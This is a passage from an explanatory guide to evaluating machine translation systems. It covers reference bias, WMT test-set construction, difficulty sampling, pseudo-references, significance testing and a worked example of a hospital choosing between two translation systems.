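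Rating sentences in isolation also hid some of the machine's errors. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) used only articles written in Chinese and asked professional translators which translation better kept the meaning. When shown single sentences, the translators chose the machine's version 49.5 percent of the time and the human's 41.4 percent, which was not a significant difference. When shown whole articles, they chose the machine's version 37 percent of the time and the human's 52 percent. In one article, Microsoft's system called the same event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who saw only the second sentence could easily miss the inconsistency.

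These re-evaluations used few raters, so Graham and colleagues ran a larger one, with around 900 different sentences per system, all from Chinese originals and shown in context. The human translation scored 80.3 and Microsoft's system 76.5, a significant difference. The original claim therefore did not hold for this system and this kind of news. This result doesn't apply to current systems, which WMT's raters have often rated as equal to or better than human translators.

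### Familiar topics and easy sentences

When a test set draws on the same kind of text every year, systems that specialise in that text score higher. For WMT 2017, Systran ran one extra round of training on WMT's news test sets from 2009 to 2016. According to *SYSTRAN Purely Neural MT Engines for WMT2017* (2017), this raised its scores on the new set by 0.31 points for German to English and 0.39 for English to German. The method is legitimate, and the gain is real for anyone who translates similar news. But it is not evidence that the system would translate hospital discharge letters better, and the effect is small compared with that of contamination.

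Easy sentences shrink the measured difference between systems. If two systems do equally well on 90 of 100 segments and one is 10 points better on the other ten, its average lead is only one point. The parity dispute offers some evidence of this, since the human translator's advantage disappeared on source texts that were themselves translations and were simpler. But those texts also differed in topic and style, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

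### References that reward translationese

Using original source texts solves only part of the problem, because the references are still translations. When a translator follows the source's word order, literal machine output matches the reference more closely and scores higher than freer wording.

In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) tested this on 22 English-to-German systems from WMT 2019. They commissioned a second set of references for the 1,997 sentences, then had linguists paraphrase both sets as much as possible without changing the meaning. For the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle", the standard German reference keeps the English order. A linguist paraphrased it to say, in German, that the problems in Harlem's churches make the bells of St. Martin's fall silent.

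| References used for BLEU | Human rating of the references | Agreement with human ranking of systems (Kendall) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WMT's | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| WMT's, paraphrased | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Second set | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Second set, paraphrased | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| WMT's and second set together | – | 0.75 |
| All four together | – | 0.75 |

The paraphrases made BLEU agree better with human judgments, even though raters judged them less accurate translations. BLEU scores for the best systems fell from over 40 to around 15 because common phrases such as ", sagte er" (", he said") no longer matched. The remaining matches more often involved content, such as the magnitude of an earthquake.

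Adding references did not help in the same way. All four reference sets together did no better than the two standard sets, and did worse than WMT's paraphrased set alone. Freitag and colleagues explain that two ordinary translations tend to have the same translationese. Paraphrases added to them contribute few new matches, so literal output keeps its advantage.

They also compared three systems that standard BLEU was known to rank in the wrong order. One was trained only on human translations, one added back-translation, and one used a second program to make its output more natural.

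| System | Human rating | BLEU, WMT's references | BLEU, paraphrased references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human translations only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With a program for more natural output | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

The worst system ranked first when scored against the standard references. In the Edinburgh result, back-translation may therefore have improved translations of original text in ways that BLEU could not detect. Scoring against the paraphrased references ranked the systems correctly, but the gaps were only 0.2 points at each step, too small to rely on for three systems. Freitag and colleagues suggest that researchers may have discarded good methods because they scored poorly against standard references.

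A freer reference is not always better. Läubli and colleagues ordered a second human translation of the Chinese articles, which an editor revised heavily for fluent English. In the edited version, 62 of 150 sentences had lost some of their meaning, compared with 22 in the first human translation and 34 in the machine translation. A metric using this version as its reference could penalise a system for keeping information that the editor had cut.

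Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, found a more favourable effect from using several references. They measured segment-level agreement for English-to-Czech translation. The best single set of references, from a good commercial agency, gave an average Kendall correlation of 0.154 over six metrics. References by translation scholars, who often restructured the sentences, gave 0.147. Scoring each output against all four sets separately and averaging the results raised the correlation to 0.166.

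The two studies tested different things. Freitag and colleagues used BLEU's own method for several references, which gives credit for a match with any of them. Averaging scores across references also lowers the score of output that resembles only one. Extra references probably help more in scoring a single segment, which has few words to match, than in a ranking over 2,000 sentences. In the Czech data, references beyond the first seven added almost nothing.

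## How to build a new test set each year

Building a test set from new texts that nobody has published or translated avoids both contamination and translated sources. In 2006, WMT took its first test sets from text that had already been published and translated, but it now collects new texts each year. Kocmi and colleagues documented where the texts in the 2025 test set came from and how the organisers chose them.

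### Collecting the texts

The organisers wanted recent texts that people had originally written or spoken in the source language. They also chose kinds of text that raters could judge without specialist knowledge. This ruled out medicine, law and patents, so a hospital that wants to translate discharge letters still has to build its own test set.

For most target languages, the English part of the set had four kinds of text:

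| Kind of text | Where it came from | Words | Segments | Documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | Opinion pieces published online in February 2025 | 8,917 | 94 | 14 |
| Social | Threads from the social network Mastodon, March and April 2025 | 8,925 | 91 | 9 |
| Speech | Automatic transcripts of YouTube clips lasting 30 to 50 seconds | 9,007 | 62 | 62 |
| Literary | Two chapters of an amateur story published in April 2025 | 9,921 | 85 | 2 |

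The organisers aimed for about 9,000 words of each kind of text so that no kind would dominate the average. They chose opinion pieces because these are usually written in a more complex style than news reports.

The organisers left most of the material they collected out of the test set. For speech, they found about 2,700 videos per language and took one clip from each. They discarded 90 percent of the clips, then checked the rest by hand and kept about a third of those. On Mastodon, they removed spam, suspected bots and accounts that posted unusually often, then picked threads by hand. They found too few Czech threads, so they used messages that people had typed into Charles University's translation service and agreed to share.

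Several professional agencies then translated the texts, because a different partner paid for each language pair. This may have made the references uneven in quality. Human raters ranked the Estonian reference above every system but placed the Serbian one sixth. For the Czech speech clips, the translators watched the videos to correct the automatic transcripts before translating them. The competing teams also received the videos, but a system that used only the automatic transcript lacked information that the reference contained.

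The teams translated the texts without seeing the references, so they could not adjust their systems to match them. While submissions were open, the leaderboard hid the teams' names to prevent anyone from publishing an early ranking. The organisers have since released the sources, references, translations and human ratings.

### Choosing texts that systems translate badly

Recent texts can still be too easy. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti et al., 2025) found that the best system for each language pair at WMT 2024 scored between 90 and 100 on almost every text. For 2025, the organisers therefore collected more news, speech and social texts than they needed and kept the most difficult. They had too little literary text to do the same.

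They measured difficulty with Sentinel-src, a neural model that predicts from the source text alone how highly people would rate a translation of it. The version they used was trained on WMT's human ratings up to 2024. They scored every paragraph, averaged the scores for each document and kept the documents with the lowest predicted quality. They then read these documents and removed any garbled ones.

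Sentinel-src rates the sentence "City get a nice easy draw at home" as difficult. A translator has to recognise that "City" is a football club and that "draw" probably means the choice of its next opponent, not a tied match. Sentinel-src rates the single word "Washington" among the easiest texts.

To test such predictions, Proietti and colleagues took one system at a time and calculated the Kendall correlation between the predicted difficulty of each text and the human score for that system's translation. They then averaged the results over systems and target languages. These are some of the results on WMT 2024 data:

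| How difficulty was estimated | Correlation with human scores |
| --- | --- |
| Sentinel-src | 0.182 |
| Translating the text with four models and scoring the results with xCOMET | 0.177 |
| Length of the text | 0.121 |
| Asking Command A, an LLM | 0.104 |
| Asking GPT-4o | 0.080 |
| Rarity of the words | −0.040 |
| Average human score of the text's translations, as an upper limit | 0.224 |

Even the actual average human score of each text reaches a correlation of only 0.224, so 0.182 is a better result than it appears. No single difficulty score can predict every result well, because systems fail on different texts and a text that is hard to translate into Japanese may be easy to translate into Spanish.

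Proietti and colleagues also used each method to pick the hardest texts from the 2024 set. Choosing long texts or asking an LLM lowered the systems' average score only slightly more than choosing at random. Sentinel-src and the four-model method lowered it much more. Both tend to favour long texts, but neither strongly favoured texts with mistakes.

### Whether difficulty sampling favours some systems

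Selecting difficult texts can distort a ranking if the texts are harder for some systems than for others. The four-model method has this problem because it picks texts that its own models translate badly. Those models would score lower on the resulting test set than other systems that are equally good.

Sentinel-src doesn't use translations of the candidate texts, but it was trained on ratings of earlier systems and may reflect their particular weaknesses. Proietti and colleagues checked how well its predictions matched the human scores of each system. The match was similar for most systems, but closer than average for ONLINE-B and weaker for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A test set chosen with Sentinel-src could therefore be unusually hard for ONLINE-B and unusually easy for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Proietti and colleagues call this check preliminary, and the differences may be due to chance because they are based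 on few language pairs.

The question matters for WMT25 because a later Gemini model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs. There is no evidence that the choice of texts helped it. One rough check is to look at its results on the literary texts, which the organisers did not select for difficulty. If Gemini's lead were much smaller on these texts, the sampling could explain it, but so could the different kind of text.

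*TACTICS* (Bathala, Shrimal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Amazon that selects test texts by their content instead. An LLM turns a company's style guide into a list of categories, such as currency formats, brand names and polite forms of address. Programs label each segment with its categories, and the method then selects segments so that rare categories appear often enough to test. In samples of 5,000 segments for each of four language pairs, an average of 73.3 categories had at least 20 segments, compared with 56.3 in random samples. For English to Hindi, where one of the two systems was better, the method revealed the difference with fewer segments than random sampling.

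Scores on the hardest documents will understate how well a system translates ordinary text. Bathala and colleagues instead kept the average amount of human correction close to that of the full collection, so their scores should be more typical. But their method requires a detailed style guide and a large collection of texts to choose from.

### Instructions, videos and missing references in 2026

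For 2026, WMT added an instruction to each text, such as to use a formal tone, follow a glossary, keep the code in a web page intact or reproduce the drawn-out spelling of "yuhuuuuuu". WMT counted ignoring an instruction as a translation error. A metric that receives only the source, output and reference can therefore give a high score to a translation that ignores the instruction.

Spoken texts came with the original video, and social media posts came with screenshots. Raters judged translations against this material, so a system could lose points by faithfully translating a mistake in the automatic transcript. In the 16 language pairs that *In the Blind* covers, 2,706 of the 3,277 documents had a video or screenshots. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.7 points on those documents and 88.6 on the rest. The gap may also reflect the kinds of text, since speech and social media posts are hard to translate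 even without a video.

WMT also encouraged translators to create references by correcting machine output instead of starting from scratch, and it planned no human reference for many language pairs. Ten of the 16 pairs in *In the Blind* had neither a human translation nor a human-corrected one. For these, the metrics task used pseudo-references, which are machine translations that a program has selected and sometimes corrected. WMT labelled every reference in the task's data as human, post-edited or pseudo. It still planned to include BLEU and chrF among the baselines.

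With a pseudo-reference, BLEU measures how closely one machine's wording resembles another's. This may still be useful, because good translations of the same text tend to share many words, but it favors systems related to the one that produced the reference.

### How a post-edited reference favours one system

An editor who corrects only the errors in a machine translation keeps the rest of its wording. In an invented example, System A outputs "The mayor promised on Monday to repair the old bridge before summer", and the editor only corrects "summer" to "winter". The edited sentence then becomes the reference.

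| System | Output | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The mayor promised on Monday to repair the old bridge before summer. | 84 |
| B | On Monday the mayor pledged to fix the old bridge before winter. | 48 |

The scores are case-insensitive. System B's translation is correct, but it scores 36 points lower than a translation with the wrong season. A translator working from scratch might have written something closer to B, or used a third wording that favoured neither system.

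The advantage shrinks if the editor rewrites freely or if each document starts from a different system's output. Anyone who publishes post-edited references should record which system produced the first draft of each, so that others can leave that system out of the comparison or check its score separately.

### References made entirely by machine

*In the Blind* describes how its researchers built the pseudo-references for WMT26. Seven models translated each document, some using several prompts, which gave up to 26 candidates. Three reference-free metrics, MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET, scored the candidates, and a program chose one. GPT-5.5 corrected some of the weakest choices.

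The first version of this process chose 154 documents that a language-identification program labelled as being in the wrong language. For Kazakh, 54 of the 198 chosen documents were in the wrong language, 51 of them in Russian. For Belarusian, 63 of 198 were in Ukrainian or Russian. The metrics had given fluent text high scores regardless of its language.

The researchers solved this with a penalty:

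adjusted score = z − 3p

Here z is how far a candidate's MetricX score is above the average for the document, in standard deviations, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The value of p is the language identifier's confidence that the text is in the wrong language, or 0 if it identifies the right one. For one document to be translated into Kazakh, two of the candidates had these scores:

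| Candidate | MetricX (lower is better) | Detected language | z | Adjusted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EuroLLM | 1.65 | Russian, p = 1 | 0.82 | −2.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.58 | Kazakh | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The Russian candidate was the best on all three metrics, so reweighting the metrics would not have removed it. With the penalty, no document in the final set had a wrong-language label. But the identifier had mistaken Indonesian for Malay in nine of the original 154 cases, so the penalty also counts against some correct translations.

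The researchers then compared system rankings based on chrF with the human ranking. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation made from scratch, the Kendall correlation was 0.83 when chrF used the pseudo-references and 0.82 when it used the human translations. This is encouraging, but it covers only one metric and the language pairs that had human translations. Those pairs did not include Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian, where choosing the right language had been hardest. Over all 16 pairs, the pseudo-references gave a correlation of 0.63.

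GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score against the pseudo-references but came eighth in the human evaluation. It had written 23 percent of those references, which may have inflated its score, although other factors could also explain the gap.

The pseudo-references also varied in quality. When the program chose a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, human raters scored it within about two points of the strongest systems in the competition. When it chose one by an open model, the score was 14 to 17 points lower. The strongest systems did equally well on both groups of documents, so the documents don't explain the gap. MetricX had given better scores to translations that people considered much worse.

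### Old texts, small samples and published answers

Anyone building a test set should check when a text first appeared anywhere, not when a particular website posted it, because models may have seen older texts in training. The Japanese literary texts in WMT25 were two stories by Yamamoto Shūgorō from 1938 and 1942, which the organisers chose partly because a digital archive had recently added them. The document in the Kazakh example, from the 2026 set, is a transcript of dialogue from a mid-twentieth-century film. The risk is greatest if a published translation exists, since experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues found that source texts alone had small and inconsistent effects.

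Yearly test sets also draw on few texts. All 85 English literary segments in WMT25 came from one story, so a system that happened to suit its author's style could have an advantage on all of them. The news segments came from 14 articles and the social segments from nine threads. Adding more texts takes a lot of work, mainly because people have to rate every system's translation of them. Although raters saw only half of the test set, the rating times that Kocmi and colleagues report for 14 language pairs add up to about 2,100 hours, compared with about 180 hours for the whole 2006 evaluation.

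Scores from different years can't be compared directly. The best systems of 2024 scored above 90 on almost every text, while in 2025 even the best system for a language pair often scored below 90. The 2025 texts were harder, and the raters and systems had changed, so the lower scores don't show that translation got worse. To measure progress, an evaluator has to run an old and a new system on the same texts and have the same people rate both. WMT requires the developers of its small open systems to release their models, so these can be run again later, but a commercial service may have replaced its old model by then.

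Once WMT publishes a test set, developers can use it to build their next systems. For example, *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* describes a system that relies on an LLM judge the team chose using WMT25 ratings. The researchers who created the pseudo-references also used WMT25 ratings to decide which metric to trust. These are legitimate uses of old data, but developers should no longer report such systems' scores on the 2025 set as if it were unseen.

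### Private test sets and test suites

One alternative is to keep the test set secret and publish only the scores. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind from the language company RWS. It covers 30 languages and has been used to test more than 50 models. The results appear on a public leaderboard, but the company has released only a few sample items, none of which are in the test.

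M-GATE also needs no reference translations. A model translates an English text into another language and then back into English, and three LLM judges from different providers compare the two English texts. The judges don't need to know the other language, which helps with languages such as Dzongkha and Kinyarwanda, where LLMs are weak. But the English can survive the round trip even when the translation is bad. If a model translates "it's raining cats and dogs" into German word for word, it can recover the English perfectly, although the phrase would puzzle a German reader. Burkert and colleagues cite this long-standing objection, along with evidence that round-trip quality correlates with one-way quality. They also checked their judges against professional annotators.

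Keeping a test set private stops its items from spreading across the web, but outsiders then can't check them for mistakes or repeat the evaluation. Testing a commercial model over the internet still sends the source texts to its provider, though the damage should be limited because no reference translations leak with them. For most evaluators, a private set works best as a second check alongside a public one, especially if its texts resemble those they need to translate.

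A test suite is a narrower collection of texts that tests one kind of problem, such as ambiguous words or grammatical gender, with its own method of checking the answers. WMT has invited researchers to contribute test suites since 2018 because serious errors can be "hidden in the average" when most of a system's output is good. The organisers add the suites' source texts to the main test set, collect translations from the competing systems and return them to the researchers, who evaluate them. Since 2026, the rules have explicitly allowed researchers to use LLMs to write and evaluate a suite, provided they describe how and introduce no bias.

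In 2025, six test suites contributed 72,449 source segments, far more than the few hundred per language pair in the main set. The results showed that leading systems still had trouble with non-standard spelling and grammar, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender. Test suites can be this large partly because they often test for one specific feature, which a program may be able to check, instead of relying on people to judge the whole translation.

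A suite's result is a poor measure of general quality, and because each suite has its own scoring, an average across several would mean little. But an evaluator can write a small suite for the errors that would do the most harm. The hospital, for example, could collect sentences with drug doses, have a program check that the translation keeps every number and unit, and ask a bilingual nurse to read the sentences that fail.

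## How to decide whether one system is better

In the 2020 WMT evaluation of Japanese-to-English translation, human raters ranked the Tohoku-AIP-NTT system first, even though it scored 25.5 BLEU points and the NiuTrans system scored 26.6. Many papers would have declared NiuTrans the better system based on those scores.

### Common practice

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers that compared at least two translation systems, all from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2010 to 2020. BLEU appeared in 98.8 percent of the papers, and 74.3 percent used it without any other metric or a human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020 that share reached 82.1 percent, although researchers had proposed at least 108 new metrics during the decade.

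Significance tests check whether a difference in scores could easily be due to chance. Their use peaked in 2011, when they appeared in 65 percent of the papers, and fell sharply after 2016.

Many of the comparisons were also unfair. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40 percent of the papers copied rival systems' scores from earlier work instead of running those systems. A copied score may come from different BLEU settings, and researchers can't run a significance test without the rival's translations. In the same two years, 38.5 percent of the papers claimed a method was better after comparing systems that used different data.

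Small differences in training data can change a system's score substantially. Marie and colleagues trained an English-to-German system on sentence pairs of up to 120 tokens, and it scored 30.9 BLEU. With a limit of 60 tokens, the same system scored 26.6. Papers rarely mention this filtering step, so a reader could mistake its effect for that of a new method. Of the papers from 2019 and 2020, 17.4 percent had all of these faults: they relied on BLEU alone, copied scores, didn't use SacreBLEU, ran no significance test and compared systems that used different data.

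Human evaluation seems to have become more common since then. *Pearmut* counts 108 translation papers at three major conferences in 2025, of which 27 did not need a human evaluation. Of the other 81, 26 (32 percent) had one, compared with at most 15 percent in the earlier survey. Part of the rise comes from more generous counting, because the newer figure leaves out those 27 papers and counts small checks of a single feature, such as terminology, as human evaluations. *Pearmut* did not count significance tests or papers that relied on BLEU alone, so its figures don't show whether those habits have changed.

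### The paired bootstrap

A system may lead because the test set happens to contain sentences that suit it. Ideally, an evaluator would repeat the comparison on many test sets of the same kind. The paired bootstrap, which Philipp Koehn introduced to machine translation in 2004, imitates this with a single test set:

1. Draw a segment at random, put it back, and draw again until the sample is as large as the test set. Some segments will appear several times and others not at all.
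2. Score both systems on this sample.
3. Repeat the first two steps, typically 1,000 times, and count how often each system wins.

The test is paired because both systems are scored on the same draws, so a sample full of hard segments affects both. Here is an invented test set with five segments:

| Segment | System A | System B | A's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| 2 | 75 | 77 | −2 |
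| 3 | 90 | 84 | 6 |
| 4 | 60 | 64 | −4 |
| 5 | 85 | 80 | 5 |
| Average | 78 | 75 | 3 |

Three possible samples give these results:

| Segments drawn | A's average | B's average | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 3, 3, 5, 2 | 84 | 79 | A |
| 4, 2, 4, 1, 5 | 72 | 71 | A |
| 2, 4, 4, 3, 2 | 72 | 73.2 | B |

Five segments allow only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible samples, so we can check them all. A wins 2,788 of them (89 percent), B wins 277, and 60 are ties. By the usual rule, A must win at least 95 percent, so its three-point lead is not significant. For BLEU, the program recalculates the pooled score for each sample instead of averaging segment scores.

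A large BLEU lead can fail this test. Marie and colleagues replaced the last sentence of Tohoku-AIP-NTT's output with one token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7 because the extra tokens lowered the n-gram precisions, but the bootstrap found no significant difference. Any given segment is missing from about 37 percent of bootstrap samples, and the two outputs are identical in samples without the damaged sentence, so the original wins only about 63 percent of the time. This result is correct for what the test measures, since the whole difference comes from one sentence, though a developer would still want to know about that sentence.

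The calculation also assumes that segments are independent. Paragraphs from one document share a topic and a style, so drawing them separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Drawing whole documents is safer, but this doesn't help when every segment comes from the same story, as with the English literary texts at WMT25.

### What a significant result leaves open

NiuTrans's lead over Tohoku-AIP-NTT was statistically significant with BLEU. With chrF, Tohoku-AIP-NTT was ahead by 0.536 to 0.535 (on a scale from 0 to 1), which was not a significant difference. The bootstrap shows how stable a metric's ranking is when the test sentences change. If the metric ranks the wrong system higher, a larger test set will only make it do so more consistently.

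A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. Suppose System B leads by 0.2 COMET points, and its lead on single segments has a standard deviation of 5. The standard error of the average lead is then 5/√n, where n is the number of segments. With 500 segments it is 0.22, and equally good systems would produce a lead this large 19 percent of the time. With 5,000 segments it is 0.07, and they would do so only 0.2 percent of the time. The same lead is now highly significant because the test set is larger. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) found in WMT data that the average difference between two systems hardly changed in larger samples, but the p-value kept falling.

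A result on one kind of text may not hold on another. Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, built translation systems for Nheengatu, an Amazonian language with 6,000 to 10,000 speakers. Adding training data that included transcribed conversation raised scores on a conversation test set by 24 to 27 chrF++ points but barely changed scores on legal and dictionary text. Drawing more bootstrap samples from the written texts could not have revealed this improvement.

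The bootstrap also doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained the system again. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs with the same setup produce different systems. After Carraro and colleagues failed to repeat two results from single runs, they required three runs for every choice between configurations and treated 0.35 chrF++ points as the noise level on their legal development set. This variation matters for a claim that a method is better, but a customer choosing between two finished systems can ignore it.

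### How large a difference people agree with

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues looked for the score difference at which human raters usually agree with a metric. They used ratings of 6,530 pairs of systems in 94 languages, an extension of the Microsoft data behind the 2021 study *To Ship or Not to Ship*. For a given score difference, they took the 300 pairs with the closest differences and counted how often the metric and the raters preferred the same system. They then fitted a curve to the results for each metric:

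agreement = a / (1 + e^(−bx))

Here x is the score difference, a is the highest agreement the metric can reach, and b sets how quickly it gets there. These are the differences needed for four levels of agreement, with COMET scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Metric | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | never |
| chrF | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
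| COMET-20 | 0.65 | 1.29 | 2.10 | 3.45 |
| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.99 |

A lead of one point therefore means about 64 percent agreement on BLEU, 70 percent on chrF and more than 90 percent on COMET-22, but only about 66 percent on the 2020 version of COMET. These figures differ partly because some metrics spread systems over a wider range of scores than others. The metrics also differ in reliability, so converting between their scales would not make them equivalent. BLEU didn't reach 90 percent agreement even for leads of six points.

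The percentages don't measure how many readers would notice the difference, because a pair counts as agreement whenever the raters' average scores favour the same system as the metric, even by a tiny margin. The figures for very small differences are also rough. At a difference of zero, the curve gives a/2, which is below 50 percent for any metric that can't reach full agreement, although a metric with no preference should agree with the raters at least half the time.

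The relationship between the systems matters even more. A lead of two BLEU points meant about 90 percent agreement when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55 percent when the systems were unrelated. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that nobody should use BLEU or chrF to compare unrelated systems. The 90 percent figure may be too high, because developers had already screened the improved versions with BLEU. The advice against chrF also looks too strict after WMT25, where chrF ranked unrelated systems better than COMET-22 did, though those systems differed widely in quality.

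When Kocmi and colleagues checked the thresholds on 1,414 system pairs from WMT 2022 and 2023, COMET-22 did better than predicted and an older reference-free COMET did much worse. The thresholds are most useful for rejecting weak claims. A gain of 0.5 BLEU alone is very weak evidence that a system is better, whatever the p-value.

### Combining a few human ratings with many metric scores

Human ratings can settle what metrics leave open, but a small sample of them gives an uncertain answer. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, reduce the uncertainty with a method called prediction-powered evaluation. People rate both systems on L segments, and a metric scores both systems on those segments and on U others. For each segment, d is the difference between the two systems' human scores and f is the difference between their metric scores. Their estimate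 of the true human difference can be written as:

estimate = d̄_L + λ × (f̄_U − f̄_L)

The bars are averages, over the L rated segments or the U unrated ones. The estimate starts from the human result and corrects for an unlucky sample. If the metric favours System B more on the rated segments than on the rest, the rated segments were probably kind to B, and the correction lowers B's lead. The weight λ sets how far to trust the metric:

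λ = Cov(d, f) / ((1 + L/U) × Var(f))

Cov(d, f) measures how much the human and metric differences vary together, and Var(f) measures how much the metric differences vary. If the metric does not help predict the human scores, λ is close to zero and the result stays close to the one from human scores alone.

A biased metric doesn't bias the estimate, provided the rated segments are a random sample. If the metric overrates B by five points on every segment, it adds five to both averages of f, and the extra five points cancel out in the subtraction. The method would fail if raters saw only the segments where the systems differed most, as they did at WMT25.

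The share of human ratings that a metric saves is:

saving = U / (L + U) × r²

Here r is the correlation between d and f across segments. A correlation of 0.4 therefore saves at most 16 percent. Gao and colleagues estimated the savings on six WMT data sets, averaged over all pairs of systems and assuming many more unrated segments than rated ones:

| Data set | Best metric | Ratings saved | Saved with BLEU |
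| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, English to German | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| 2022, English to Russian | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| 2022, Chinese to English | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| 2023, English to Chinese | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| 2023, Japanese to English | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| 2024, Czech to Ukrainian | MetricX | 12.4% | 4.3% |

These savings are modest. With the best metric, an evaluator who planned 200 ratings per system could manage with 163 to 181, while BLEU would help almost not at all. Having people rate both systems on the same segments reduces the number of ratings needed by more. Rating the two systems on different segments raised the variance of the human result by an average of 16 to 181 percent, depending on the data set. To make up for the largest increase, people would have to rate 2.8 times as many segments.

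The stronger argument for the method is that its margins of error are accurate. Gao and colleagues treated a complete set of human ratings as the truth, then repeatedly drew small samples from it. Intervals based only on the LLM judge GEMBA should have contained the true difference 95 percent of the time, but did so about 30 percent of the time. With human ratings added, the intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time.

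The standard test can be unreliable on very small samples. In simulations with 20 rated segments, it gave a false positive for equal systems up to 12.3 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. A permutation test adapted to use both kinds of score stayed close to 5 percent.

### A worked decision

In this invented example, a hospital translates discharge letters with System A and is considering System B, from another company. The hospital has two test sets: one paragraph from each of 600 discharge letters, and one from each of 500 recent news articles. The letters are confidential, so the hospital includes the news set to let outsiders repeat part of the test. Before looking at any scores, the hospital decides to base its choice on the results for the letters.

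The comparison uses chrF, COMET-22 and an LLM judge that neither company used in development. System B's makers say they trained it with xCOMET as a reward.

| Test set | Metric | A | B | B's lead | Bootstrap samples won by B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | chrF | 58.1 | 57.3 | −0.8 | 4% |
| News | COMET-22 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 1.1 | over 99% |
| News | LLM judge | 86.0 | 86.4 | 0.4 | 67% |
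| Letters | chrF | 61.0 | 61.9 | 0.9 | 88% |
| Letters | COMET-22 | 82.0 | 82.5 | 0.5 | 94% |
| Letters | LLM judge | 81.0 | 83.1 | 2.1 | 99% |

For news, A scores significantly higher on chrF and B scores significantly higher on COMET-22, but neither result is convincing. A's lead is less than a point, and chrF is unreliable for differences that small between unrelated systems. B's training on xCOMET may have inflated its COMET-22 score. The hospital therefore has no grounds for saying which system translates news better.

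On the letters, all three metrics favour B, but only the judge's result is significant, and with six tests that could be luck. If the systems were equally good and the tests independent, B would be significantly better on at least one of the six by chance 26 percent of the time. B's lead of 0.5 on COMET-22 corresponds to less than 80 percent agreement with raters, before any allowance for its training.

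The hospital therefore draws 120 of the 600 paragraphs at random. Medical translators score both translations of each paragraph under ESA, without knowing which system produced them. B's scores are 3.0 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 16 points. The standard error is 16/√120, or 1.46, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 5.9 points.

The judge's scores can narrow this a little. The judge favoured B by 2.5 points on the 120 rated paragraphs and by 2.0 on the other 480. Its differences have a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.4 with the human ones, so λ is 0.26:

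estimate = 3.0 + 0.26 × (2.0 − 2.5) ≈ 2.9

The new interval runs from 0.2 to 5.5 points. An interval this narrow would otherwise have required 138 human ratings, so this approach reduces the number of ratings needed by 13 percent.

The translators also noticed wrong doses in one of A's translations and five of B's, all in different paragraphs. If both systems were equally prone to such errors, a split at least this uneven would occur 22 percent of the time, so this isn't proof that B is more dangerous. But the harm from a wrong dose can far outweigh the benefit of three more points of average quality. The hospital keeps System A for now and tests both systems on several hundred more sentences that contain doses. If B makes no more of these errors than A, the hospital has good reason to switch.

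The hospital can claim only that, on its own discharge letters, medical translators rated B slightly higher on average. It can't claim that B is safer or that it translates better in general. It also can't claim that B's training method is better, because the two companies used different training data. To support that claim, a researcher would have to train both systems on the same data, preferably several times.

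Anyone who publishes such a comparison should report:

- where the test texts came from, when they first appeared, and how many segments and documents they contain
- both systems' scores on every metric and test set, including results that point the other way, such as chrF on the news articles
- the metric signatures, and the judge's exact model and instructions
- any metric that either developer used for training, filtering or reranking
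- the significance test, whether it drew segments or documents, and how many comparisons and system versions the evaluators tried
- who rated the translations, under which protocol, how the evaluators chose the segments, and the interval around the result
- the translations themselves where confidentiality allows, so that others can run their own tests instead of copying the scores
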